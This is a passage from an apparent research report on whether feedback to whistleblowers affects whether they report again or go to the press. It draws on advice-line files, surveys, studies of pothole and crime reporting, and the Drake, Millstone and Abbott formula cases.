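| Grievance procedure | 37 | 68 | 36 | 6 |
| Regulator | 31 | 54 | 29 | 4 |
| Other outside body, such as the police | 22 | 52 | 19 | 4 |
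| Union | 15 | 19 | 6 | 1 |
| Journalists | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Other or unknown | 19 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

### One concern, step by step

Suppose a carer in a nursing home notices that the night staff fill in the medication charts before giving the drugs. The carer first tells the line manager, as 52% of callers did, and nothing changes, which is the usual experience. Among callers who told a line manager first and whose file records a result, only 11% saw the wrongdoing stop or had confidence in an investigation.

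The carer then writes to the home's senior management, the most common second recipient. The odds there are little better, at 13%. On the third attempt, the carer takes the concern to the care regulator. Of the 18 people who went to a regulator at this stage and whose files record a result, 12 expected a serious investigation.

The files contain 64 cases that went from line manager to higher management and ended there, and only five that continued to a regulator. Another 27 people went straight from their line manager to a regulator.

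Reporters who reach a regulator have usually told somebody else first. Of the 93 people whose last recorded recipient was a regulator, all but 18 had made an earlier attempt to report. This fits the FCA's survey, in which the most common reason for contacting the regulator was that an employer had ignored an internal complaint. Many people who hear nothing from a regulator have therefore already failed to get a satisfactory response from their employer.

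Vandekerckhove and Phillips conclude that reporters look for a more independent recipient each time, rather than simply giving up on their employer and going outside. The counts mostly support this. Line managers and higher management received 74% of first attempts, 47% of second and 19% of third. Regulators and other outside bodies received 6%, 22% and 34%.

The grievance procedure, the most common third recipient, is an exception because the employer runs it and it exists for employees' complaints about their own treatment. The researchers note that people tended to use it after suffering retaliation, so by the third attempt many callers were probably fighting about their own job as well as the original wrongdoing.

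### Does it help to try again?

Callers most often said that, as far as they knew, nothing happened after they raised a concern. In the 2013 report, 74% of callers whose result is known said this after the first attempt, 63% after the second and 44% after the third. Vandekerckhove and Phillips also group callers who had confidence in an investigation with those who said the wrongdoing had stopped. This group grew from 16.1% after the first attempt to 24.7% after the second.

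A change in recipients, rather than persistence, could explain the rise between first and second attempts. Regulators and other outside bodies did far better than managers both times, and they received a much larger share of the second attempts. If each kind of recipient had done as well the second time as the first, this change alone would have raised the figure to about 27%, slightly above the actual result. Higher management did worse with second attempts (13%) than with first ones (20%).

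The improvement seems to come from going to someone else. A carer who gives up on an unresponsive manager and contacts the regulator is acting sensibly, and employers that want concerns raised internally would have to offer better prospects than most of these employers did. But the numbers for regulators are small, with 19 known results at the first attempt and 32 at the second. People with stronger evidence may also be more willing to approach a regulator.

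The code for inaction, "nothing is done", is ambiguous because it covers both callers whose employer had ignored them and callers whose employer had responded by denying that anything was wrong. It also covers any recipient that had acted without telling the caller. The researchers did not code whether callers had received feedback, so it is impossible to tell from the files whether a caller had met with silence, a disappointing reply or real inaction.

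Some callers who thought nothing was happening were probably mistaken or had called too early to know. After any single attempt to raise a concern, only about 4–6% said the wrongdoing had stopped. Yet it had stopped in 21 of the 39 cases whose files record the final outcome. Those 39 cases are not typical, because the charity rarely learns how a case ends.

### People missing from the files

People whose managers fix the problem promptly have little reason to call an advice line, so callers are disproportionately people whose reports failed. Advice-line records therefore exaggerate how often recipients do nothing and how often reporters try again.

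The files also contain nothing after a person's last call to the charity. Of the 868 people, 384 have only one recorded attempt. Some may have given up, but others may have got what they wanted, or followed the charity's advice, gone to a regulator and never rung back. Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich interpret the fall in numbers from one attempt to the next as a loss of motivation, but they also say that the vast majority of callers never tell the charity what they did next, so the numbers also fall when people keep reporting but stop ringing.

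Donkin, Smith and Brown (2008), in *How do officials report?*, avoided the first of these problems by surveying the staff of 118 Australian public agencies, whether or not they had sought advice. About 850 respondents had reported wrongdoing that affected the public interest. 97% of their reports started inside the agency, and 90% stayed there. They had told an average of 1.9 recipients, close to the advice line's 1.7 attempts per caller.

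A smaller survey in 15 of the agencies reached people with more complicated cases. They had told 4.3 recipients on average, and 38% had reported outside their agency at some point. Neither survey included former employees, some of whom may have lost their jobs for reporting externally, so both probably understate how common external reporting is.

Donkin and colleagues also measured trust in management. Staff who had reported only internally scored 3.36, against 2.76 for those who had gone outside at some stage. The researchers think that the way management handled the first report probably lowered the trust of the second group. That would fit the belief that a bad response destroys trust, but they measured trust only once, after the reports. The lowest score, 2.62, belonged to the 80 or so people who had gone outside first, before management had any chance to mishandle that report. At least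 some of the distrust may therefore have come before the report. (These scores include people who reported personal grievances or reported as part of their job.)

Staff may take a concern outside their organisation because its procedure directs them there, as well as because they distrust it. Lewis and Vandekerckhove (2015), in *Developments in whistleblowing research 2015*, analysed a survey of 15,120 staff of NHS trusts, the bodies that run England's hospitals and many other health services. Among those who had raised a concern, 39.5% were satisfied with the internal response, 38.2% took the matter further inside and 10.9% took it outside. The main reason for going outside was a lack of confidence in the internal procedure. Yet staff who had followed their employer's whistleblowing procedure were the most likely to go outside, even though those who had not followed it, or did not know whether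 one existed, were the least likely to be satisfied. The researchers' explanation is that the procedures name outside bodies as the next step for an unresolved concern.

### Silence or reprisal

Reporters may also escalate because they are punished. Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe interviewed more than 200 American whistleblowers for a 1999 study, which Vandekerckhove and Phillips summarise. Most had not set out to be whistleblowers. They told their line manager and then senior management, expecting each to fix the problem, and considered going to outside authorities only after both had failed them.

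Rothschild and Miethe found that these people usually hardened because management tried to discredit or punish them, which they call "the major catalyst" in turning a concerned employee into a "persistent resister". Retaliation convinced reporters that they were right and made them want to clear their own names as well. If retaliation is the main reason reporters escalate, a letter explaining the progress of the case would do little to stop them. But the interviewees came from a list of people who had asked a support group for help, and such a list probably overrepresents people who suffered retaliation.

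Another American study offers only partial support. *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers* reports that retaliation was associated with women's decisions to report again through external channels, but not with men's.

In the British files, reprisal seems to explain only some of the moves to another recipient. Only 331 of the 868 callers mentioned how management had treated them, and 93% of those described reprisals or dismissal. The other 537 mentioned no reaction, good or bad. Vandekerckhove and Phillips reasonably infer that these people rang mainly because their report had achieved nothing, although advisers may sometimes have failed to ask about management's reaction or to write down the answer. The researchers do not show whether callers who had suffered reprisals were more likely to try another recipient than callers whom management had ignored, which would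 be the most useful comparison here.

Marit Skivenes and Sissel Trygstad came closer to studying feedback in their 2010 research on Norwegian public employees. They defined "strong" whistleblowing as reporting again after getting no "improvement in, explanation for, or clarification of the reported misconduct". According to Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 36% of the whistleblowers did this. The definition sensibly recognizes that an explanation may settle the matter. But it includes only employees who got no explanation, so the 36% cannot show that explanations stop people from reporting again.

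The share of Norwegian reports that had any effect fell from 50% in 2010 to 39% in 2018, according to surveys compared in the research institute Fafo's *Whistleblowing in Norwegian working life 2018* (2018). The share of reporters who would report again also fell, from 82% to 70%. The futility theory predicts this fall, but sanctions may also help explain it, since the share of reporters who suffered them rose from 13% to 19%. Yet the share of people who reported wrongdoing they had come across barely changed, from 53% to 52%, perhaps because many of those who report in any given year are doing so for the first time.

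### How often reporters turn to journalists

In all of these records, reporters seldom go to journalists, even when they escalate. The table compares journalists with regulators and other public watchdogs.

| Group | Went to a journalist | Went to a regulator or watchdog |
|---|---|---|
| UK advice line, share of all attempts | 0.7% | 7.8% |
| Australian public employees who had reported | 0.7% | 3.5% |
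| Australian employees with more complicated cases | 6.3% | 25.0% |
| NHS trust staff who had gone outside | 1.8% | 24.1% |

The NHS percentage represents about five of 274 staff. The 274 turned most often to unions (38%) and professional bodies (35%). In the main Australian survey, journalists were on average the ninth recipient, but that average is based on about six people.

The advice-line files allow a rough test of the claim that silence leads to public disclosure. About 470 callers said nothing had been done after their first attempt. Across all the files, only six later attempts went to journalists, so at most about 1% of those callers are recorded as going to the press. Another 87 later attempts went to regulators and 183 to higher management. Some callers may have contacted a journalist after their last call, and the charity's advice may have discouraged others, since it concerns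 how to stay within the law's protection. But most people had made one or two attempts before they first rang, so the advice cannot explain all of the difference.

The other four attempts that went to journalists were first attempts, so these callers did not go to the press because an official channel had ignored their concern. Two of the four were executives, although the sample contained only 22 executives. Executives have few people above them to tell and may go to the press early for that reason, but two people are too few to establish this.

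These figures do not rule out that silence makes reporters much more likely to go to a journalist. If 0.2% of those who receive a proper answer did so, compared with 1% of those who hear nothing, silence would make it five times as likely, but 99% of those who heard nothing would still not do it. The records would look much as they do now, because none of them separates reporters who received an answer from those who did not.

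The evidence on further reports is stronger. More than half of the advice line's callers had raised their concern again, usually with another official recipient. An agency that doesn't answer whistleblowers should therefore expect many more of them to go to another manager or authority than to a newspaper.

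## Experiments and data on repeat reporting

Surveys and case files do not establish whether feedback makes people report again. People whose reports get a good response may have stronger evidence or more trust in authority than others, and either could explain why they report again. An experiment removes such differences by assigning feedback at random.

### What a good experiment would look like

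Suppose a regulator randomly assigns each new whistleblower to one of two groups. One group gets only an acknowledgement. The other also gets progress updates, and final feedback when the case closes. A separate team writes the letters, and the investigating officers do not know which group a reporter belongs to, so follow-up is on average the same in both. Over the next few years, the regulator counts how many people in each group report something new.

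The count of later reports has to exclude repeats of the original concern. A person who hears nothing may send the same complaint again just to find out what happened, and counting it would make silence appear to encourage reporting. The regulator would also need to know about reports made elsewhere, since someone who switches to another agency has not stopped reporting.

This experiment would measure the effect of feedback, but people may also report again because the recipient of their report fixed the problem. Feedback and fixes usually occur together, because recipients that fix problems have more to tell. An agency that wants more reports needs to know which one matters, since improving its letters costs much less than improving its investigations.

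Records of pothole and crime reports are useful for studying how feedback affects future reporting, because many people report more than once.

### Potholes in Britain

FixMyStreet is a British website that forwards reports of problems such as potholes, broken streetlights and graffiti to the local council. In *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto analysed 399,364 reports from 154,957 users to see whether people reported again more often after a successful first report.

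In the raw data, 24.1% of users whose first problem was marked "fixed" sent a second report, compared with 13.6% of other users. But users themselves had marked about 80% of all the fixes on the site, and someone who returns to record a repair is already a keen user and probably more likely to report again whatever the council does. The researchers therefore excluded everyone who had marked their own first problem as fixed. The council or another user had marked the problem as fixed within 35 days for 3,655 of the remaining 78,626 people.

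Some users send a second report before anyone has dealt with the first, which could also skew the results. The researchers therefore counted only fixes in the first 35 days and only new reports between then and the end of the year. They controlled for the date, the council, the type of problem and whether the user had attached a photo, which they took as a sign of commitment. They estimated that 11.6% of users would report again without a fix and 18.2% with one, a difference of 6.6 percentage points, or 57% in relative terms.

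The estimate hardly changed when the researchers moved the cut-off to anywhere between 15 and 60 days. Dropping the keen users caused a subtler problem, because it removed them mainly from the comparison group. A keen user whose neighbour happened to record the repair first stayed in the successful group. When the researchers put the keen users back and counted their problems as unfixed, the effect shrank but remained strong. They say their method cannot prove cause and effect, but they have dealt with the most obvious alternative explanations.

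Sjoberg and colleagues treat a fix as a sign that the council acts on reports. But the site also e-mails the reporter when somebody else marks the problem as fixed, so successful users got a message as well as (presumably) a repair. Users whose council made the repair but told nobody count as unsuccessful. The study therefore compares people who got both a repair and a message with a group in which some got only a repair and others got neither. Feedback may account for some of the 57%, but the data cannot show how much.

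Users also did not need a fix to report again. Because few users had a fix on record within 35 days, the estimated rates imply that more than nine in ten of those who reported again had not had one.

### Photographs in Boston

A change to a phone app in Boston comes closer to separating the effect of the message from the effect of the repair. Residents used the app, Citizen's Connect, to ask the city to clear snow, fill potholes or remove graffiti. When the city closed a request, it told the resident how it had resolved the problem. From September 2014, city workers could add a photo of the finished work or of the people who did it. All of these residents were therefore told that the work was complete, and those who received a photo also had some proof.

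Buell, Porter and Norton (2017), in *Surfacing the Submerged State*, compared how often 21,786 users made requests before and after their first photo. Afterwards, users made about 0.4 more requests a month, a 60% increase on a base of about 0.7. They also reported 38% more kinds of problem, so they were not just repeating the same complaint. The increase lasted for 11 months.

Photos were not randomly assigned. Whether a resident got one depended partly on which crew did the work, and crews that take photos may also do better repairs. Residents who were temporarily reporting more often were also more likely to get a photo, and they might have kept reporting at that rate without one. Comparing residents with their own earlier record removes permanent differences between people but not temporary changes like this.

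Photos helped much less when the city left many requests unresolved. The published coefficients imply that a photo made no difference to residents whose requests the city resolved about 60% of the time. The gain peaked at about 0.6 extra requests a month when the city resolved 84%, and fell to 0.3 when it resolved all of them. Below 60%, residents who had seen a photo made fewer requests than expected, but only 3% of those with a photo were in that range, so this estimate is not reliable. Still, a regulator like the FCA, which acts on about a third of the cases it closes, should not expect to gain as much as Boston did from showing people the work it has done.

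The same researchers ran a small randomised experiment on disclosing bad news. They showed 125 Boston residents one of three versions of a website about the city's repairs. The first gave only totals, the second added a map of the requests that residents had opened and the city had closed the day before, and the third also showed the large backlog of unresolved requests. A later version of the paper, *Surfacing the Submerged State* (2020), reports that the map of recent work raised trust in government by 14%. Adding the backlog eliminated that gain, but trust was no lower than with the totals alone.

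This result is mildly encouraging for agencies that fear disclosing their failures. But the experiment had only about 40 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate loss of trust. The participants were also judging the city's general record, which is easier to forgive than the rejection of one's own report.

The later version also includes an experiment on why visible work has these effects. Seeing the work made people think that the government was trying harder. It also made them think that contacting the government would make a difference, which is the opposite of a futility belief.

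### Victims who call the police again

Crime victims have more at stake than people who report potholes, and the police often cannot give them the result they want. *Prior Police Contact and Subsequent Victim Reporting* (Xie, Pogarsky and colleagues, 2006) used data from the US National Crime Victimization Survey for 1998 to 2000. Interviewers question everyone aged 12 or over in about 50,000 homes up to seven times, six months apart, so researchers can follow the same person from one crime to the next.

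Among people who had been victims before, 41% reported the latest crime to the police. They were more likely to report it if the police had made an effort to investigate the earlier crime, but whether the police had arrested anyone made no difference. This supports the view that a recipient of reports can keep people reporting by taking them seriously, even when it doesn't get a result.

The survey relies on what victims say the police did, so it counts an investigation only if the victim knew about it. The finding therefore concerns feedback as well as follow-up. But victims' answers about whether the police had taken a report or promised to investigate did not predict later reporting. Promising to investigate takes an officer little effort, and victims may have learned to discount such promises.

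The effect appeared only when the victim had personally reported the earlier crime. The police response to a crime against someone else in the household made no difference, even when the two crimes were similar. If workplaces are like households in this respect, good feedback to one reporter may do little to encourage colleagues.

In *Fair Treatment or Preferred Outcome?* (2003), Hickman and Simpson reached nearly the opposite conclusion about domestic violence. They used data from a late-1980s experiment in Metro-Dade County, Florida, that randomly assigned whether police arrested the suspect. Women were more satisfied with the police when officers treated them fairly and when they got the outcome they wanted. But only the outcome helped explain who would call again. Women who wanted an arrest were more likely to call again if the police had made one. Unfair treatment also appeared to be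 associated with more calls, though the researchers suggest the link may be spurious.

The two American studies can be reconciled because the national survey did not ask victims whether they wanted an arrest. An arrest may encourage those who wanted it and discourage those who didn't, leaving an average effect close to zero. Whistleblowers also want different outcomes. One engineer may want a manager dismissed, while another wants only a faulty valve replaced and would be dismayed if someone lost their job over it.

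Both studies have some selection bias. In Florida, only 385 of the 907 eligible women completed both interviews. Still, the results show that people can be satisfied with their treatment without being more likely to report again.

Evidence for procedural justice is stronger when researchers measure intentions. Koster (2017), in *Victims’ perceptions of the police response as a predictor of victim cooperation*, interviewed 201 Dutch crime victims twice, a month apart. Victims who thought the police had treated them fairly and worked hard on their case felt a stronger obligation to obey the law, and those who felt that obligation were more willing to cooperate with the police in future. But willingness was already 4.75 out of 5 at the first interview, which left little room for it to rise. Koster also replaced the questionnaire statement that the police "kept me informed and followed up" with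 one about efforts to catch the offender, so the study provides very little evidence about feedback, as opposed to effort and courtesy.

People who already get on well with the police may both notice more investigative effort and report more crimes, in which case effort would predict reporting without causing it. Slocum and Vaughn (2026), in *Disentangling the Relationships among Prior Police Contact, Victim Cooperation, Investigatory Effort*, examine how victims' encounters with the police over the past year relate to the investigative effort they describe.

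### Experiments on whistleblowing

Simulated reports let researchers change one feature at a time. In the doctoral dissertation *The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system*, Young (2015) asked participants to read an exchange between an investigator and an employee reporting financial wrongdoing. People tend to find anonymous whistleblowers less credible than named ones, but two-way communication narrowed this gap.

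Young's experiment suggests that contact with the reporter can improve the follow-up, but it does not show whether reporters who get replies report again, because its participants were judging a reporter. An investigator who can ask an anonymous employee about a particular invoice has more reason to believe the report and more information to follow up. The ideal trial would not measure this benefit, because it keeps the investigators apart from the people writing the letters.

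Weak sanctions may do damage that feedback cannot repair. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory version of a company reporting system in which punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, as the paper says it usually is in practice. It concludes that such a system may backfire. The experiment concerns what happens to wrongdoers rather than what reporters hear, but a company with such a system would have little good news to give reporters in its final feedback.

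### Do company hotlines answer?

For *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), Soltes sent up to four messages to each of 250 randomly selected large and medium-sized listed American companies through their online hotlines. Each message described an invented concern about a possible problem and asked for guidance. He allowed two weeks for an answer and ignored automatic acknowledgements.

| Concern | Messages sent | No answer | Average days to first reply |
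|---|---|---|---|
| A city councillor wants to use the company car park | 152 | 9.9% | 5.1 |
| Staff are holding back invoices | 161 | 7.5% | 4.1 |
| A colleague appears in a photo of a neo-Nazi rally | 164 | 11.6% | 4.2 |
| Staff who drink with a client get the client's work | 161 | 11.2% | 5.3 |

Of the 638 messages, 64 (10%) went unanswered. The larger problem was reaching the hotline. About a fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle, such as a dead web page, a disconnected telephone line or an e-mail address that returned messages to the sender. One supposedly anonymous e-mail hotline accepted messages only from employees' company accounts. An employee whose report is lost in a faulty web form may wrongly conclude that the company ignored it.

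The high response rate seems to conflict with the British advice line's files, but those files mostly cover reports that failed, and Soltes measured only the first reply, without continuing the conversation. He also asked questions that plainly needed an answer and counted a request for more details as a reply.

Soltes notes that companies typically do not tell the reporter the outcome of a case, even when they dismiss somebody, because they worry about privacy and lawsuits. Several companies wrote that they would not share it. A reporter at one of these companies could therefore get a helpful reply within a week and then never learn what the company did.

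His sample probably makes hotlines in general look better than they are, since smaller companies are less likely to have dedicated compliance staff. Because the test involved no real reporters, it cannot show whether a prompt reply makes anyone more likely to report again.

### From potholes to careers

The 57% from FixMyStreet should not be applied to whistleblowers, because reporting a pothole takes a few minutes and puts nobody's job at risk. Sjoberg and colleagues assume that people weigh the expected benefit of reporting against the effort and risk, as in the earlier Bayesian example. On that assumption, a slightly better chance of success can be enough to persuade someone to report a pothole, but it may not persuade someone who could lose their career by reporting.

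Feedback could also have a larger effect on whistleblowers. Someone who reports a pothole can check the road, but a former employee who reports falsified accounts usually depends on the recipient for any news. If a photo of a shovelled pavement encourages people to report again even when they could have checked the pavement themselves, a letter with the only news of an investigation might encourage whistleblowers more.

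Women who call the police about a violent partner are probably the closest of these groups to whistleblowers, because they are reporting somebody they know and may suffer for it. In a Florida study from the 1980s, getting the outcome they wanted mattered more to them than fair treatment. This is only one study, but it casts doubt on whether well-written letters alone will persuade people to report again when reporting is dangerous for them.

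None of these studies randomly varied what real whistleblowers heard and then counted their later reports. Such a trial would need about 460 people in each group to have the customary 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on FixMyStreet, from 11.6% to 18.2%. The FCA receives about a thousand reports a year, a third of them anonymous, so it could fill both groups in roughly 16 months. But employees come across new wrongdoing much less often than residents come across potholes. If both rates were a tenth as high, the trial would need about 5,300 people in each group, and recruiting them would take the FCA 15 years.

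Hospitals could find out much sooner whether feedback increases reporting, because their staff file incident reports all the time. A group of hospitals could choose wards at random, send full feedback to the staff there, and compare their number of reports with that of other wards a year later. The result might not apply to whistleblowers, who usually risk much more.

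## Cases in which reporters heard nothing

No trial has varied the feedback whistleblowers receive, so the belief that silence sends them to the press rests largely on well-known cases. In the usual account, someone warns the authorities, is ignored, and then calls a journalist. Three American cases have enough official records to check that order of events. The records also help show whether whoever received the warning did nothing, acted slowly, or acted where the whistleblower could not see it.

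### Thomas Drake and the classified audit

Around 2000 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, had two projects to handle growing digital traffic. A few of its own staff had developed one, ThinThread. The other, Trailblazer, was a bigger programme that relied largely on commercial technology and was not due to start working until 2009. The agency's director cancelled ThinThread in the weeks before the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Eddington, a policy analyst who later spoke at length to ThinThread's developers.

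Three of the developers retired at the end of October 2001. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they spent the next months trying unsuccessfully to get the congressional inquiry into the attacks to listen to them. In September 2002, they and Diane Roark, who had overseen the NSA for the House intelligence committee, reported waste, fraud and abuse allegations about Trailblazer to the hotline of the Defense Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog. Drake, a senior manager who was still at the NSA, became the investigators' key source. By his own account, he had also raised concerns with his superiors, the NSA's inspector general and Congress.

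The Defense Department's inspector general investigated the complaint. The resulting report, *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems*, is dated 15 December 2004, 27 months after the complaint. Many interviewees asked the auditors not to reveal their names because they feared reprisal by management. The NSA disputed the findings, rejected two of the six recommendations and agreed only in part with the other four.

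Drake knew about the investigation because he was helping with it, but the public saw no result. The inspector general classified the report and numbered its 50 copies. In 2006 *The Baltimore Sun* published articles about Trailblazer's failings, and Drake was one of the reporter's sources.

The auditors' conclusions became public only in June 2011, after a campaign group, the Project On Government Oversight, requested the report under the Freedom of Information Act. The auditors had found that the NSA was "inefficiently using resources" on a system that could not fully exploit the available intelligence, according to Government Executive's *A Whistleblowing Precedent* (2011). So the criticisms Drake leaked had already appeared in an official report that almost nobody could read. Even the released version had about 100 paragraphs blacked out, and Eddington notes that 80 of them were marked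 unclassified.

By then the government had prosecuted Drake under the Espionage Act for keeping secret documents. Most of the charges concerned documents related to his help to the auditors, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste*. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and in June 2011 he pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour of exceeding his authorised use of a government computer.

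The inspector general's office investigated the complaint and largely agreed with it, although people often cite the case as an example of an ignored whistleblower. The office had no power to make the NSA change course. Better feedback might have made a leak more likely. If the office had sent Drake a summary in January 2005, he would have learned that the auditors shared many of his criticisms, that the NSA's management rejected their advice, and that the public would not find out. Someone already thinking of calling a journalist could easily have taken that as a reason to do it.

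The audit also did not address all of the developers' original concerns. They had retired because they feared that the government was using their technology against Americans, according to the Cato Institute. The allegations still legible in the released audit concern wasted money, neglected alternatives and altered studies, so even a full reply about Trailblazer's budget would not have addressed their fear of surveillance.

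Drake later complained to the same inspector general that the government had retaliated against him, and the office rejected the complaint. In a statement carried by Common Dreams (2015), he called the result a "shoddy seven-page Report of Investigation" that covered five months of an ordeal lasting more than a decade. He thanked an advocacy group and the press, rather than the inspector general, for letting him see it. He had used an official channel again even after going to a newspaper, although he had more reason than most people to think it futile.

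### George Galatis and the fuel pool

Millstone Unit 1 was a nuclear reactor in Waterford, Connecticut, owned by Northeast Utilities. When a reactor shuts down for refuelling, workers move hot used fuel into a pool of water to keep it cool. Galatis, an engineer at the company, objected that Millstone routinely moved its entire core into the pool. This put 580 fuel assemblies in a pool authorised to hold only a third as many, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Engineer Asks NRC To Close Own Nuke Plant*.

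Galatis raised the problem inside the company in 1992 and got a slow, partial response. In March 1994 an adviser named Partlow wrote two memos backing him. According to Time's *Nuclear Warriors*, the cover story that later made Galatis famous, Partlow scolded the company for taking so long to reply and suggested rewarding Galatis for his willingness to work within the system. Partlow also urged managers to tell Galatis that they appreciated his concern for safety. That might have helped, but Galatis wanted them to fix the cooling. Managers set up another task force and changed the procedure so that workers moved the fuel in stages, but they did not modify the cooling system.

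In this case, the closest thing to plain inaction was at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. Its project manager for Millstone 1 told the NRC's inspector general that he had always known the plant moved its full core, and had learned in June 1993 that this was a problem. He did not tell his superiors, and more than two years passed before Galatis made a formal complaint to the NRC.

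On 21 August 1995 Galatis and a citizens' group, We the People, petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC's later summary, they alleged that the company had knowingly violated its operating licence for about 20 years and asked the NRC to refuse a licence amendment on refuelling. *The Christian Science Monitor* covered the petition within days. A federal official told the newspaper that this might be the first time a utility employee had sought the government's help to close a nuclear plant he helped oversee.

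The formal complaint and the public disclosure happened at almost the same time. Galatis had waited three years for his employer, but the public learned of the problem before the NRC had time to answer the petition.

The NRC's staff then reviewed the safety questions, its Office of Investigations looked for wrongdoing by the company, and its inspector general examined the NRC's own conduct. On 8 November the staff held a public meeting near the plant. They discussed whether moving the full core was safe, but would not discuss the company's past conduct because the investigations were still open. The next day they authorised the practice, subject to new safeguards (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *NRC Staff Authorizes Full Reactor Core Offload at Millstone Unit 1*, 1995).

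On 30 November the NRC's chairman wrote to Senator Joseph Lieberman about the inspector general's findings (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1995). According to the letter, regional staff had known that Millstone moved its full core during refuelling. The inspector general concluded that the resident inspectors had not realised that this departed from the plant's safety analysis.

Within three months, then, Galatis had a clear answer about the future, and it was the opposite of what he had asked for. He waited much longer for an answer about the past. On 25 May 1999 the NRC cited the company for four violations in moving fuel before 1993 and proposed no fine, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Staff Cites Northeast Nuclear Energy Company for Spent Fuel Pool Violations* (1999). For most of those years there was an investigation that he could know about but not follow. (The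 NRC now has a set procedure for writing to people who raise concerns.)

*Time* put Galatis on its cover on 4 March 1996, more than six months after the petition. By then the NRC was investigating the dispute and had ruled on the amendment, and the inspector general's report was public. If silence from the NRC pushed Galatis towards publicity, it was the silence before August 1995, when an NRC employee knew of the problem and kept it to himself.

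### The complaint about Abbott's infant formula

In August 2020, Abbott Laboratories dismissed an employee of its infant formula plant in Sturgis, Michigan. The former employee filed a discrimination complaint with a state agency soon afterwards, according to a CNN report carried by the broadcaster KION. On 16 February 2021, the former employee's lawyer sent the US Labor Department a complaint about practices at the plant. Three days later, the department forwarded it to an e-mail inbox for whistleblower complaints at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates infant formula.

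Nobody at the FDA acted on it for more than 15 months. The job of watching the inbox belonged to a coordinator, and the post had been vacant since January 2020. A member of staff who was covering for the coordinator archived the message by mistake, as the FDA told the auditors who wrote the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Food and Drug Administration's Inspection and Recall Process* (2024). (HHS is the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department.)

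This is the clearest example of no action in the three cases. The lawyer responded in October 2021 by sending the FDA a second complaint with similar allegations, by courier to seven officials and by e-mail to several of them and to district staff. So many copies suggest that the lawyer no longer trusted sending a complaint to a single address, though a careful lawyer might send any urgent complaint this way.

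If the FDA had routinely acknowledged every complaint within a week, as European law requires, the lawyer would have had reason to ask about the first one by early March 2021, and the mistake could have been discovered sooner.

The second complaint did get an acknowledgement, and the auditors' timeline shows what followed.

| Date | What the FDA did | Contact with the reporter's side |
|---|---|---|
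| 21 October 2021 | Began planning an inspection | Acknowledgement by district staff |
| 4 November | Discussed the complaint with its criminal investigators | None listed |
| 8 November | Discussed it with the investigator who had inspected the plant in September | None listed |
| 7 December | Decided to hear from the reporter directly | Request for an interview |
| 22 December | Interviewed the reporter | Interview |
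| 30 December | Announced an inspection to Abbott, then postponed it because of a COVID-19 outbreak at the plant | None listed |
| 31 January 2022 | Began the inspection | None listed |
| 14 February | Senior leaders received the complaint | None listed |
| 17 February | Warned the public, as Abbott began a recall | Public announcement |

For nearly seven weeks after the acknowledgement, the FDA was doing work that the reporter could not see. It was also slow to inspect, starting 102 days after the complaint. The auditors found that nothing had prevented the FDA from inspecting before it interviewed the reporter, and FDA officials agreed that they could have acted sooner. A progress update in November would have let the reporter know about the work, but it would not have sped it up.

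The acknowledgement may even have been falsely reassuring. It showed that the complaint had reached the FDA, but the paper copies for senior leaders never arrived, probably because the mailroom was short of staff during the pandemic. District staff had the e-mail and did not pass it on to those leaders. The FDA could probably have met Europe's deadlines for acknowledgement and feedback while its most senior officials still knew nothing about the complaint.

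On 28 April 2022, ten weeks after the recall, House Appropriations Committee chair Rosa DeLauro entered the 34-page October complaint into the record of a hearing. She said that she had received it from the whistleblower that week and that the FDA had "reacted far too slowly", according to her office's *DeLauro Shares Whistleblower Report, Contaminated Infant Formula Led to Hospitalizations and Deaths* (2022). The whistleblower had spoken to FDA staff and could see that the agency had inspected the plant, so silence from the FDA is a poor explanation for the timing of the disclosure to her. DeLauro explained why she published the complaint but not why the former employee gave it to her.

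In June 2022 a question from the press led the FDA to search for the lost February complaint, which staff found on 7 June. Two days later the agency adopted new procedures for the inbox. Abbott said it had been unable to confirm the February allegations and believed the complaint came from an employee it had dismissed for serious violations of its food safety policies (Pezenik, 2022, *Abbott, FDA were warned about formula plant a year before recall*).

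FDA inspectors found *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that can kill young infants, in parts of the plant that did not touch the product. They could not match it to samples from sick babies, and the FDA has not directly linked any illness or death to the plant's formula. In September 2026, Abbott agreed to pay about $385 million to settle the government's civil allegations about its manufacturing practices (Department of Justice, *Abbott Agrees to Pay Over $384M to Settle Allegations*, 2026). Earlier that year, the department had closed a parallel criminal investigation against the wishes of prosecutors who wanted felony charges (Lynch, *Baby formula maker Abbott Labs to pay nearly $385 million*, 2026). A reporter would have waited almost five years to learn the final outcome.

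The HHS auditors made nine recommendations, none of which concerns what the FDA tells a whistleblower. One was to train several people to watch the inbox, and another was to update senior leaders regularly on open complaints. The FDA had carried out both by the end of April 2025, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. These changes should make the FDA less likely to lose a complaint.

In 2025, workers at the same plant told ProPublica that it was taking shortcuts in cleaning and in testing for microbes. Abbott called these claims "untrue or misleading". One of the workers had complained to the FDA that February and exchanged messages with the agency, which would not tell ProPublica whether it was investigating. The workers said they spoke up because they feared a baby would fall ill, and the article does not attribute their decision to silence from the FDA. People who think a danger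 is urgent may go to the press before an agency could be expected to report back.

### Selection bias in famous cases

None of the three cases closely follows the familiar story of an ignored whistleblower who goes to the press. The February complaint about Abbott, the only report that the recipient ignored completely, led to another report to the same agency. Galatis became publicly known through a formal petition. Drake's case comes closest, but he went to a newspaper after an investigation had largely supported the complaint.

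Case histories are still the best evidence of how silence can lead to disclosure. A survey would probably have recorded both Drake and the former Abbott employee as people who saw no result. The documents show that Drake had helped to produce a secret report and that the Abbott employee's first complaint was in an e-mail archive, two failures that need different remedies.

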